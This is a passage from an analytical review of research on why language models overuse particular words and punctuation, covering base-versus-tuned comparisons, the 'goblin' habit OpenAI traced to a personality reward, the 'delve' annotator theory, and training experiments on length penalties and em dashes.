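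The base version of Llama 3.1 already predicted ChatGPT's abstracts slightly better than human ones, whereas the two older base models did not. Its pretraining text may have included more writing by AI assistants than theirs, though the experiment did not test this.

To test whether raters favour the focal words, Juzek and Ward recruited 201 people in India to choose between abstracts with and without them. The 607 usable ratings showed no significant preference overall. When the first sentence contained "delve", participants preferred the version without focal words, perhaps because they already associated "delve" with ChatGPT. Juzek and Ward consider the result inconclusive, partly because forcing ChatGPT to use particular words may have made those abstracts worse.

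### Two scores for comparing people, base models and tuned models

In June 2026, Juzek, Ming and Hernandez published a larger comparison, *Fully Automated Identification of Lexical Alignment and Preference-Stage Shifts*. They aimed to find overused words without selecting them by hand, and to estimate how much of the overuse appeared after pretraining. They sampled 42,000 PubMed abstracts, 4,200 from each year between 2012 and 2021, and split each at the sentence boundary nearest its middle. They used the first half as the prompt and the second half as the human text.

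The researchers had base and tuned models continue every abstract. The models had 4 to 8 billion parameters and came from six families: Falcon 3, Gemma 3, Llama 3.1, Mistral, OLMo 2 and Yi 1.5. The base models received only the text, while the tuned models also received an instruction to reply with only the continuation. All used greedy decoding and could not repeat any sequence of four tokens. The researchers cleaned the human and model texts in the same way and took a window of 50 tokens from the same relative position in each. They then calculated the smoothed prevalence of every lemma, as in the study of 34 languages.

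A word's Lexical Alignment Score is its prevalence in a model's text minus its prevalence in the human text. If a word occurs in 18% of the model's windows and 10% of the human ones, its score is 0.08. A negative score means the model underuses the word.

The Triangulated Preference Shift is meant to isolate the overuse that appears after pretraining. With *T*, *B* and *H* for the word's prevalence in the tuned model's, base model's and human windows,

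shift = min(*T* − *H*, *T* − *B*) − max(0, *B* − *H*)

Suppose a word occurs in 10% of human windows, 12% of the base model's and 20% of the tuned model's. The tuned model's rate is 0.10 above the human rate and 0.08 above the base model's. The shift is the smaller of these two differences, 0.08, minus the base model's excess over the human rate, 0.02, which gives 0.06.

Subtracting the base model's figure from the tuned model's gives 0.08 instead, which already leaves out the base model's excess over people. The score subtracts that excess a second time. If the base model were at 18%, the score would be 0.02 − 0.08 = −0.06, even though tuning had made the word more common. The score is therefore useful for finding words that clearly became overused after pretraining, but it does not measure how much tuning added.

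If the base model uses a word less than people do, the score counts only the part of the increase from tuning that goes beyond the human level. If the word's rate is 10% for people, 6% for the base model and 10% for the tuned model, the score is rightly zero, because tuning has corrected an underuse.

The results for individual words, averaged over the six families, show why the base models are needed. The researchers published the 20 highest values on each measure, so some entries are only upper limits:

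| Lemma | Base models' excess over people | Tuned models' excess over people | Triangulated Preference Shift |
|---|---|---|---|
| these | 0.022 | 0.162 | 0.112 |
| furthermore | at most 0.021 | 0.077 | 0.075 |
| highlight (verb) | at most 0.021 | 0.059 | 0.057 |
| suggest | 0.096 | 0.093 | at most 0.052 |
| result (noun) | 0.132 | at most 0.059 | at most 0.052 |

The base models overuse "suggest" as much as the tuned models do. Comparing only the tuned models with people would put the word near the top of a list of AI words, and readers could wrongly blame tuning. Greedy decoding is a likely reason for the overuse, since "these results suggest that" is a very probable way to continue an abstract. Repeating the experiment at temperature 1 would test this. By contrast, "furthermore" and "highlight" became overused mainly after pretraining.

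"Delve" does not appear among the top words, as one would expect from scores based on differences instead of ratios.

### Closer to people overall, but not on content words

The researchers also combined the word scores into one figure for each model, by squaring the score of every running word, averaging the squares and taking the square root. Human text does not score zero, because it contains many of the same words. On a further 8,400 abstracts, the human texts scored 0.0304 and the models scored as follows:

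| Family | Base | Tuned |
|---|---|---|
| Falcon 3 | 0.0346 | 0.0306 |
| Gemma 3 | 0.0332 | 0.0326 |
| Llama 3.1 | 0.0331 | 0.0338 |
| Mistral | 0.0333 | 0.0320 |
| OLMo 2 | 0.0345 | 0.0317 |
| Yi 1.5 | 0.0329 | 0.0304 |

In five of the six families, the tuned model was closer to human writing than the base model. When the researchers counted only nouns, verbs, adjectives and adverbs, this pattern reversed in four families and weakened in the others. Function words strongly influence the overall figure, so tuning can improve that figure while moving the model further from human writing on the content words that readers notice.

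The results hardly changed with the random seed. With windows of 40 or 60 tokens, base models were still further from human writing than tuned models. The procedure also found 240 of the 291 marker words that Kobak and colleagues had identified in published abstracts. This overlap is weaker evidence if any positive score counted as a match, because many words would then match by chance.

*Isolating LLM Lexical Bias* (Ming, Hernandez and Juzek, 2026) also divides the tuned model's overall shift score by the base model's for each of the six families. The ratio is above 1 in all six, and the stated values range from 1.19 for Llama to 1.73 for Falcon. But a word can have a positive shift only if the tuned model uses it in more windows than the base model does, so the tuned model's text will contain more such words almost by definition. A ratio above 1 is therefore not independent evidence that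 tuning caused the skew, though the size of the ratio is informative.

Despite its name, the Triangulated Preference Shift cannot separate preference learning from instruction tuning, because it uses the model from before and after both stages but not between them. In the example with 12% for the base model and 20% for the tuned one, the score would be the same whether the prevalence after instruction tuning was 13% or 19%. Ming and colleagues acknowledge this and use "preference learning" broadly for the training that follows pretraining. They add that the score is observational and does not establish a cause.

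Their paper also shows how an average can mislead. Most tuned models used a larger share of words of French or Latin origin than their base versions did, but in Llama the overall share fell. The share rose among Llama's nouns and among its adverbs, but the tuned model used fewer of both.

### Checkpoints between the base and final models

Separating the two stages requires a checkpoint from between them. The first part of the split then divides further:

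tuned − base = (tuned − instruction-tuned) + (instruction-tuned − base)

*Not X, but When* (Peng, Jing and colleagues, 2026) tracked the Mandarin equivalent of "not X, but Y" across training stages in five families of small open models. The construction became more common with instruction tuning in all five, and rose again in the two families that also had a checkpoint after preference learning. Public preference data for these two families is consistent with the second rise. The preferred answers were 15% more likely than the rejected ones to contain the construction in one data set, and 27% more likely in the other.

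Most of these models used the construction less than people did, even after tuning, so a rising rate does not by itself show overuse. The human texts contained it 0.94 times per 10,000 Chinese characters, while ten of the twelve open checkpoints were below 0.5. The comparison is approximate because people wrote their texts in response to different prompts. Peng and colleagues describe their evidence as observational, since later checkpoints differ in more than one aspect of their training.

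A skew can also appear at one stage of training and shrink at later ones. In *The One-Word Census*, Parikh (2026) gave 105 models the request "Pick a word", and 46% of their answers were "serendipity". The base version of OLMo 3.1 32B never gave this answer in 199 attempts. The model gave it 14% of the time after instruction tuning, 7% after preference learning, and 2% after reinforcement learning. Comparing only the base and final models would have missed most of the effect. The word appears in only 395 of the 2.15 million instruction-tuning examples.

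The same study shows how unmatched prompts can exaggerate a stage's effect. In 96 categories, such as trees and tools, the share of OLMo's answers that matched the other models' most common answer rose from 23% in the base model to 54% after instruction tuning, and stayed below 60% after that. But the base model had to continue raw text, so part of the rise came from learning to answer the question.

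Parikh also compared the probabilities that the model gave the leading answers in each category. The base model already ranked the common answer first in 68% of categories. Instruction tuning did not increase this figure, but it did make the common answers more probable relative to the alternatives. Some of the skew was therefore present in the base model's probabilities before it showed in the answers.

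Even a clean result for one stage may apply only to the data used in that stage. Karouzos and colleagues measured how much answers to the same prompt differed in meaning, and compared two versions of OLMo 3 with their shared base model:

| Stage | Change in OLMo 3 Think | Change in OLMo 3 Instruct |
|---|---|---|
| Instruction tuning | −62% | −38% |
| Preference learning | −4% | −23% |
| Reinforcement learning | +4% | −5% |

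Each change is a share of the base model's variety, averaged over 15 tasks. Both versions went through the same kinds of training, but Think's instruction-tuning data came from only two other models, while Instruct's came from a wider range of sources. A researcher who studied only Think would attribute nearly all of the loss to instruction tuning, while one who studied only Instruct would attribute a substantial share to preference learning. The comparison does not fully isolate the effect of the data, because Instruct began its instruction tuning from Think's instruction-tuned checkpoint.

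### Elias and the lighthouse

When a model's training data is open, researchers can check directly whether the model overuses a word because the word was common in that data. Hamilton and Mimno (2026), in *Elias in the Lighthouse, Again?*, did this for stories. They gave five simple requests, such as "Write a story", to Claude Haiku 4.5, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, GPT-5.4 Mini and a 7-billion-parameter OLMo reasoning model. Each model answered each request 1,000 times, producing 20,000 stories in total.

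At least one of 11 words appeared in 88.3% of the stories. The words were three names (Elias, Mara and Elara), seven occupations and "lighthouse". A lighthouse appeared in 51% of the stories and the name Elias in 27%. Of the three names, Elias was the most common in Gemini's stories, Mara in GPT's and Elara in OLMo's.

Only OLMo has public training data, so its own stories give the fairest comparison. The rates per million words were:

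| Word | OLMo's stories | Published novels | Fiction in pretraining text | Stories in later training data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Elara | 6,626 | 0.0 | 1.2 | 108 |
| lighthouse | 1,959 | 5.5 | 4.6 | 10.1 |
| Elias | 893 | 2.7 | 4.0 | 52.7 |
| librarian | 304 | 5.3 | 5.9 | 11.5 |

OLMo used "Elara" about 60 times as often as the stories in its later training data did, and thousands of times as often as the fiction in its pretraining text. Hamilton and Mimno identified the fiction with a classifier that, in a test, mislabelled about a third of non-fiction passages as fiction. Such mislabelling could make the rates in the training data look too low, but even a tenfold error would leave most of these gaps very large. Stories posted on Reddit also hardly ever contained "Elara".

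Of the 78,958 stories in OLMo's later training data, about 3,050 contained one of the 11 words. Stories with these words made up 3.0% of those used for instruction tuning, 8.0% for preference learning and 10.9% for reinforcement learning. The preference-learning figure covers only the preferred answers. The model learns from the contrast between preferred and rejected answers, so if 8% of the rejected stories also contained these words, the comparisons would have done little to increase its use of them.

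Hamilton and Mimno speculate that training may teach the models to avoid adult material and characters under copyright, such as those in fan fiction. Many stories in the later training data contain one or the other, so a quiet tale about a lighthouse keeper may be one of the few familiar kinds of story left. They leave the question to future work.

Other explanations fit the same counts. People who ask for fan fiction usually name the characters, while "Write a story" specifies no characters or setting. Among training stories that answer requests like this, the share with an Elara or a lighthouse could be much higher than 4%. Counting only those stories would make the comparison fairer.

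Training may also have exaggerated a small preference, much as sampling at a low temperature does. Suppose one name has a probability of 4% and 96 others have 1% each. Squaring the probabilities and rescaling them raises the first name to 14%, and taking the fourth power raises it to 73%. A name can therefore be rare in the training data and still dominate the output, as long as it is more common than any other name.

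The study cannot show when in training the words became so common, because it generated stories only from the finished OLMo model. It measured the tuned model, the training corpus and the reference corpus, but not the base model. Sending the same requests to OLMo's intermediate checkpoints would provide the missing data, although a base model may not respond to "Write a story" by writing one.

### Models with no public base version

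For most commercial assistants, researchers can measure only the tuned model and the reference corpus. Juzek and colleagues left ChatGPT out of their study because OpenAI has published no base version since GPT-4. Even the tuned model's rate depends on settings that outsiders may not control. In Parikh's census, setting the temperature to 0 had no apparent effect on 47 of the 105 models, including every Claude model and every GPT model from GPT-5 onwards.

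Open corpora can still narrow the possibilities. If a closed model uses a word 60 times per million words, and the word appears 5 to 20 times per million in the same register of several open pretraining corpora, the model probably uses it 40 to 55 times per million more than its own pretraining text does. The model is then unlikely to be simply reproducing pretraining frequencies. This comparison would not show whether the increase came from demonstrations, preference learning or decoding, and the estimate would be wrong if the secret corpus contained a lot of text written by assistants.

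We can also compare two models built on the same base. We don't need to know the base model's rate, because it cancels out when we subtract one model's rate from the other's. According to DeepSeek's documentation, as Parikh reports it, the company built V3-0324 and V3.2 on the same pretrained model, with some continued training for V3.2. In the census, their most common answers differed in 40 of the 96 categories. V3-0324 gave the same answer all eight times in 35 categories, and V3.2 did so in 7. These differences must have arisen after the original pretraining. When a company does not reveal whether two versions share a base, a change between them could come from any stage.

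Results from open models can at most suggest which training stage produced a skew in a commercial model. The five commercial models that Peng and colleagues tested used the Mandarin construction between 2.4 and 8.7 times per 10,000 characters, while no open checkpoint exceeded 1.41. In open models, the rate can rise during either instruction tuning or preference learning, but the stage that raises a small model's rate from 0.1 to 0.4 may not be the one that raised a commercial model's rate to 8.7.

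## Testing a suspected cause by experiment

Comparing checkpoints shows when a skew appears, but several things usually change between them. Preference learning, for example, brings new prompts, new answers and a new training algorithm. If a word becomes more common at that stage, any of these could be the cause.

An experiment changes one suspected cause and keeps everything else the same. For example, a researcher who suspects that a model overuses "furthermore" because of its preference data could train two copies of an instruction-tuned model on the same pairs of answers, but replace "furthermore" with "also" throughout the second copy's data. Both copies then answer the same prompts with the same decoding settings. If "furthermore" becomes equally common in both, its presence in the preference data is not the cause. Repeating the training with several random seeds shows how much two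 copies differ by chance.

Such experiments are expensive with large models. Researchers therefore often use small models, or test only one step of a longer explanation.

### The goblins in ChatGPT

OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) describes how the company looked for the cause of a single overused word. In November 2025, after the launch of GPT-5.1, users complained that the model was oddly overfamiliar. OpenAI checked the model's verbal habits and included "goblin" and "gremlin" because a safety researcher had noticed them. In an observational before-and-after comparison, OpenAI found that the use of "goblin" in ChatGPT had risen by 175% since the launch, and "gremlin" by 52%. OpenAI doesn't give the starting rate, but the words did not seem common enough to cause alarm.

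GPT-5.4 used them more. This time OpenAI found that most mentions of "goblin" came from users who had selected "Nerdy", one of ChatGPT's optional personalities, which produced 2.5% of all responses but 66.7% of the mentions. The average Nerdy response had about 78 times as many mentions as the average response without it ((66.7 ÷ 2.5) ÷ (33.3 ÷ 97.5)). This evidence is also observational, because users chose the personality themselves, and those who like it may talk more about fantasy games. The Nerdy system prompt also asked for playful language, and sending the same questions with and without that prompt would separate its effect from that of the users.

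OpenAI next examined the rewards used in reinforcement learning, where the model writes several answers to the same task and receives a score for each. It compared answers that contained "goblin" or "gremlin" with answers to the same task that did not. The reward designed to encourage the Nerdy personality gave higher scores to the answers with those words in 76.2% of the data sets. If the words made no difference, we would expect about 50%.

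Comparing answers to the same task rules out differences between tasks, but the evidence is still observational. Answers that mention goblins may have been more playful in other ways, and the playfulness may have raised their reward. Replacing "goblin" with "bug" in the same answer and scoring it again would isolate the effect of the word.

The Nerdy reward applied only when the model had the Nerdy prompt, yet the words also became more common without the prompt. OpenAI tracked the rates with and without the prompt during training and found that they rose by nearly the same proportion. For illustration, if mentions per thousand answers rose from 20 to 60 with the prompt, a proportional rise without it would be from 1 to 3. OpenAI concluded that the habit had spread from Nerdy answers to the rest. But anything else in the same training run that favoured creatures could have raised both rates.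 A second run without the Nerdy reward would test this, and OpenAI does not report one.

The habit could also pass from one model to the next, because OpenAI reuses some of its models' answers as training data. A search of the instruction-tuning data for GPT-5.5 found many examples with "goblin" and "gremlin". Further investigation found that mentioning raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons had become a habit too, while most uses of "frog" were legitimate. These findings don't show how much the reuse of answers contributed to the habit.

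In March 2026 OpenAI retired the Nerdy personality. It also removed the reward that favoured creatures and filtered out training examples that mentioned them. Mentions of creatures by GPT-5.4 Thinking then fell, as expected, since the Nerdy personality had produced two-thirds of them. But retiring a prompt does not retrain a model, so this fall would have happened whatever had caused the habit.

GPT-5.5 complicates the result because it used the words more than GPT-5.4 did, even though it never offered the Nerdy personality. OpenAI says it started training GPT-5.5 before it found the cause, so this model does not test the new rewards and filtered data. The rise fits OpenAI's account, since the training data contained mentions of goblins, but it would also fit a cause unrelated to Nerdy. For Codex, its coding agent, OpenAI added an instruction that suppresses mentions of goblins but does not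 remove the underlying tendency from the model. Graphite found that models from GPT-5.1 to GPT-5.5 overused "goblin", so the new rewards and filtered data may have worked from the next version onwards, though that version probably differs from GPT-5.5 in many other ways.

### Do people prefer the overused words?

OpenAI designed the Nerdy reward, but a slight preference for certain words among human raters could have a similar effect. Juzek and Ward (2025) tested for such a preference in *Word Overuse and Alignment in Large Language Models*, after their earlier rating study was inconclusive.

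The first step was to look for words that preference learning might have made more common. The base and tuned versions of a small Llama 3.2 model continued 9,853 PubMed abstracts, and each word received a score based on how much more often the tuned version used it. "Nuanced", for example, rose from 0.6 per million words in the base version to 51.4 in the tuned version. A text's score is the sum of its words' scores.

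The tuned model then wrote 500 versions of each of 50 abstracts from keywords. Juzek and Ward kept only versions of 90 to 110 words and removed any that contained "delve" or another of the 21 focal words from their earlier study, because participants might recognize these as signs of AI. They paired the highest-scoring version of each abstract with the lowest-scoring one and used the 30 pairs with the largest gaps. The high-scoring versions had an average score of 7.2 and an average length of 105 words, compared with 1.7 and 104 words for the low-scoring versions.

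The researchers recruited 400 people, 90% from Africa and 10% from Southeast Asia, because companies often hire raters in such regions. Each participant saw 20 pairs and chose the version they preferred in each. Removing inattentive participants and very fast answers left 4,039 ratings. Participants chose the version with more of the overused words 52.4% of the time.

A chi-squared test gave a *p*-value below 0.01, but it treats all the ratings as independent. They are not, because each pair received about 135 ratings, and anything else that makes one version better affects all of them. Juzek and Ward also fitted a model that allows for differences between pairs and between participants. They report a highly significant result, but they tested the preference against 0%, when the relevant comparison is with 50%. Their figures imply a standard error of about 1.6 percentage points, so the preference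 is only 1.5 standard errors above 50%, with a *p*-value of about 0.13. The evidence for a general preference is therefore weak, and a firmer answer would require more pairs.

"Nuanced" is an exception. When the high-scoring version contained it, participants chose that version only 46.6% of the time, compared with 54.5% for the other pairs. Juzek and Ward noticed this only after the experiment and suggest that the word may have stood out to participants. These pairs had the largest gaps in score because "nuanced" scores so high, so the design should have made the preference for the high-scoring version strongest here.

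The two versions of an abstract may also differ in sentence structure or clarity. The researchers looked for such differences and found no clear pattern, but could not rule them out. Changing only individual words in a single text, such as replacing "nuanced" with "detailed", would avoid the problem.

If the raters who produce real preference data have the same slight preference, the version with more overused words would win about 52,400 of 100,000 similar comparisons. Someone reading the data would not notice so small a difference, but training could amplify it. The result applies only where people make the choices, and in OLMo 3's data, described in the previous section, a fixed rule or another model made most of them. Where preference data is public, researchers can also count the words in preferred and rejected answers, as Peng and colleagues did for the Mandarin construction.

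### Did "delve" come from annotators in Africa?

A popular explanation for ChatGPT's use of "delve" is that it learned the word from annotators, the workers who write or rate answers for training. In April 2024, Alex Hern wrote in The Guardian that "delve" is much more common in Nigerian business English than in England or the United States, and that annotators had passed it on to the model (summarized in Willison 2024). Others name Kenya, where OpenAI employed workers to make ChatGPT less toxic, according to a 2023 report in Time, but that work may not have involved writing answers or judging their style.

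Establishing the claim would require evidence that:

- "delve" is more common in these annotators' English than in other people's, in the same register
- annotators from these countries wrote or rated answers for ChatGPT
- they used "delve" in their answers, or preferred it, more than other annotators did
- training on their work makes a model use "delve" more than training on other annotators' work does

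The evidence on word frequency is mixed. Ugwuanyi (2026), in *AI systems and the reproduction of (standard) language ideologies in World Englishes*, checked "delve into" in NOW, a large corpus of online news. The phrase was most common in several Asian varieties of English, including those of Malaysia, Hong Kong and India, while Nigeria and Ghana were not near the top. This is evidence against a special link with Nigeria, but Nigerians could still use the phrase more than people in Britain or the United States do, as Hern claimed. News is also a different register from business English. Juzek and Ward found no support for the theory in the International Corpus of English, but that corpus is too small to settle the question.

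In *Stylistic Transfer from Annotator Communities to Large Language Models*, Chooi (2026) looked for a natural experiment, in which outside events change the suspected cause. Between the releases of Llama 2 and Llama 3.1, the annotation company Scale AI closed its platform in Nigeria. Chooi thinks Meta highly likely used Scale AI's annotators. If so, Nigerians may have helped train Llama 2 but not Llama 3.1.

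Chooi had base and tuned versions of Llama 2 and Llama 3.1 answer the same prompts, and compared the frequencies of two-word sequences in their answers with those in Nigerian and American texts. The base models were about equally close to the two varieties. Llama 2 was closer to Nigerian English after tuning, while Llama 3.1 was slightly further from it. The tuned Llama 2 also avoided contractions, as formal Nigerian English tends to.

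This fits the theory, but the American texts may differ from the Nigerian ones in register as well as dialect. The sequences that pointed towards American English included "do you", "I was" and "and then", which are typical of conversation and stories, so Llama 2 may simply have become more formal. Its instruction-tuning data also differed from Llama 3.1's. Chooi acknowledges both problems.

The counts for "delve" itself are very small:

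| Text | Two-word sequences with "delve" | Per million sequences |
|---|---|---|
| Nigerian English | 5 | 12 |
| American English | 22 | 3 |
| Llama 2, base | 1 | 4 |
| Llama 2, tuned | 7 | 31 |
| Llama 3.1, base | 2 | 8 |
| Llama 3.1, tuned | 12 | 49 |

Each use of a word normally falls in two such sequences, so the Nigerian figure probably represents two or three uses. The ratio of the tuned model's rate to the base model's is higher for Llama 2 (8) than for Llama 3.1 (6), as the theory predicts. But the difference between the two rates is larger for Llama 3.1 (41 per million, against 27 for Llama 2), and Llama 3.1, which supposedly had no Nigerian annotators, used "delve" more. Chooi concludes that the counts are too small to decide the matter.

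The preference experiment does not help test the theory either, because it excluded texts with "delve" and, although most of its participants were African, had no comparison group from elsewhere. Chooi suggests training identical models on feedback from different English-speaking populations. A cheaper test would ask people in Nigeria, Kenya, India and the United States to choose between texts that differ only in "delve" and "examine". But many people now associate "delve" with ChatGPT, so their choices may not match those of annotators in 2022. The theory remains possible but unproven.

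### A penalty for length

*Why is AI-generated language so hard to understand?* uses a training experiment to test the suspicion that rewards for correct answers, combined with pressure to use few tokens, lead models to write densely. The researchers trained a small model, Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, to turn structured descriptions of events into single sentences. A correct sentence earned one point, minus a penalty for each token.

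Most of the events allowed both a shorter and a longer correct wording, such as "knew the answer was wrong" and "knew that the answer was wrong". The researchers tried four penalties, from 0 to 0.1 points per token, each with and without a second term, of strength *β*, that discourages the model from moving away from its original probabilities. They trained each combination with three random seeds, for a total of 24 runs.

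If *λ* is the penalty per token and *Δ* is the number of tokens saved by the shorter wording, the best strategy for the model is

ln(new odds of the shorter wording) = ln(original odds) + *λΔ* ÷ *β*

Suppose the original model uses each of two wordings half the time, the shorter one saves one token, and *β* is 0.04, as in the experiment. The best share for the shorter wording is then 56% with a penalty of 0.01, 68% with 0.03 and 92% with 0.1. A small but consistent reward can therefore change a model's habits a lot.

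In the experiment, larger penalties made shorter wordings more common. Without the restraining term, every penalty above zero led the model to omit an optional "that" more than 98% of the time in the constructions it had trained on, whereas people include or omit the word depending on context. With neither a penalty nor the restraining term, the share of short wordings ranged from 0% to 100% depending on the random seed. A researcher who compared only one run with a penalty and one without could therefore have found a huge effect or none.

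As expected, the model learned to save tokens in its training task. It also began to omit "that" in phrases it had not trained on, such as "sure that" and "so that". Of the four less similar constructions the researchers tested, only one changed. The model came to prefer "the old house's roof" to "the roof of the old house", and only without the restraining term. It did not become more likely to choose active sentences over longer passive ones, or "to" over "in order to". In the remaining pair, "all the cookies" and "all of the cookies", the original model already nearly always chose the shorter wording.

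The experiment shows that a length penalty can cause a preference for some denser constructions, at least in a small model with an artificial task. It did not test whether a penalty also produces strings of nouns or unusual verbs, which the researchers found in larger models. It also does not show that companies trained those models with such a penalty, and the researchers note that training on human feedback tends to reward longer answers.

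The formula also shows how the slight preference in Juzek and Ward's experiment could become a large skew. Reward models commonly convert preferences into rewards by taking the logarithm of the odds, so a preference of 52.4% would become a reward difference of ln(52.4 ÷ 47.6), or 0.096. The best strategy would then multiply the odds of the preferred version by 11 with *β* at 0.04, or by 2.6 with *β* at 0.1. Training may stop before reaching this point, and the two versions differed in many words, so a single word would probably gain less.

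### Fine-tuning on tweets

Training can also reduce a skew. In *When Detection Fails*, Dawkins, Fraser and Kiritchenko (2025) trained four assistants, including GPT-4o, on up to 2,000 random tweets from 2019. They compared tweets generated by the original and retrained models with 11,000 human tweets from before March 2022 on controversial topics such as Brexit and climate change.

They measured each difference with the rank-biserial correlation. This is the share of human–model pairs in which the model's tweet has the higher value, minus the share in which the human's does. It is 0 when neither side tends to be higher. Some of the results for GPT-4o were:

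| Feature | Original GPT-4o | After training on tweets |
|---|---|---|
| Emojis | 0.92 | 0.05 |
| Length in characters | 0.60 | 0.08 |
| Contractions | 0.39 | −0.02 |
| Adverbs | 0.26 | 0.05 |
| Mentions of other users | −0.47 | 0.11 |
| Hashtags | 0.26 | −0.29 |
| Ratio of capital to small letters | −0.15 | −0.18 |

Most of the differences nearly disappeared, although the model went from using too many hashtags to using too few. In a separate test, human readers were only 54% accurate at telling the retrained GPT-4o's tweets from human ones.

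A small amount of further training removed much of the skew, which is strong evidence that the model's architecture did not make that part of it unavoidable. The result does not identify the original cause, because training on tweets could correct a habit whether it came from the pretraining text or from preference learning. The retrained models would also need testing in other registers, since they may now write news articles in the style of tweets. Training another copy on 2,000 news articles and asking it for tweets would show how much of the improvement came from the tweets and how much came from further training on any human text.

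### Em dashes and Markdown

Freeburg (2026) proposes in *The Last Fingerprint* that models' em dashes come from Markdown formatting, in which dashes and hyphens mark list items and section breaks. Freeburg suggests that models learn to treat dashes as boundaries in general. When a user asks for plain prose, the headings and lists disappear, but em dashes can remain because they are also ordinary punctuation. Later training makes em dashes more or less common.

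To test this, Freeburg had 12 models write essays of about 1,000 words on everyday topics, with and without an instruction to write flowing prose and avoid Markdown. The instruction removed nearly all Markdown from every model's essays, but its effect on em dashes varied. A further test of four models added a condition that banned em dashes explicitly. The rates per 1,000 words in that test were:

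| Instruction | GPT-4.1 | DeepSeek V3 | Claude Opus 4.6 | GPT-5.4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No restriction | 11.51 | 8.66 | 8.46 | 0.75 |
| No Markdown | 8.20 | 4.75 | 0.19 | 0.15 |
| No Markdown or em dashes | 3.86 | 1.57 | 0.00 | 0.00 |

These results show that some models keep using em dashes even when told not to, but they are weak evidence about why models use them. The experiment changed the instructions given to models that were already trained, while the theory is about their training data. Models could also keep using em dashes after an instruction that doesn't mention them, whatever the original cause.

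Claude's em dash rate fell almost to zero when the instruction was to avoid Markdown and write "flowing prose". Either part of the instruction could have caused the fall, so the result does not establish a link between em dashes and Markdown. Testing the two parts separately would help identify the cause. Freeburg also argues that other prestigious punctuation, such as the semicolon, does not persist in the same way under the instruction, but the study counted only em dashes and Markdown features.

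Freeburg also compared the base and tuned versions of Llama 3.1 8B. The base version used four em dashes in 8,186 words (0.49 per 1,000), and the tuned version used none in 9,241. Freeburg treats the four as a sign of a tendency learned from Markdown, but any model trained on books and newspapers could produce that many, since the eight human essays used as a baseline averaged 3.23 per 1,000 words. Two larger Llama and GPT models might also differ in their training data, so the difference in their em dash rates does not isolate the effect of later training.

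Freeburg cites another explanation, Sean Goedecke's suggestion that the habit comes from digitized nineteenth-century books, which used many em dashes. Raters may also have preferred em dashes because they look educated. Freeburg considers both explanations compatible with the Markdown theory and acknowledges that the theory is hard to disprove. Later training could have strengthened the tendency in a model that uses many em dashes or suppressed it in one that uses none, so either result fits the theory. The rapid changes between recent versions of Claude and ChatGPT also fit it, but they would fit the other explanations too.

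A better test would be to train small models from scratch on different versions of the same corpus. One version would keep its Markdown, and another would drop the Markdown symbols but keep every em dash in the prose. If the model trained on the first version used more em dashes in plain prose, this would support Freeburg's theory. A third model, trained on the corpus without its nineteenth-century books, would test Goedecke's. Counting em dashes before any instruction tuning or preference learning would keep later training from obscuring the result.
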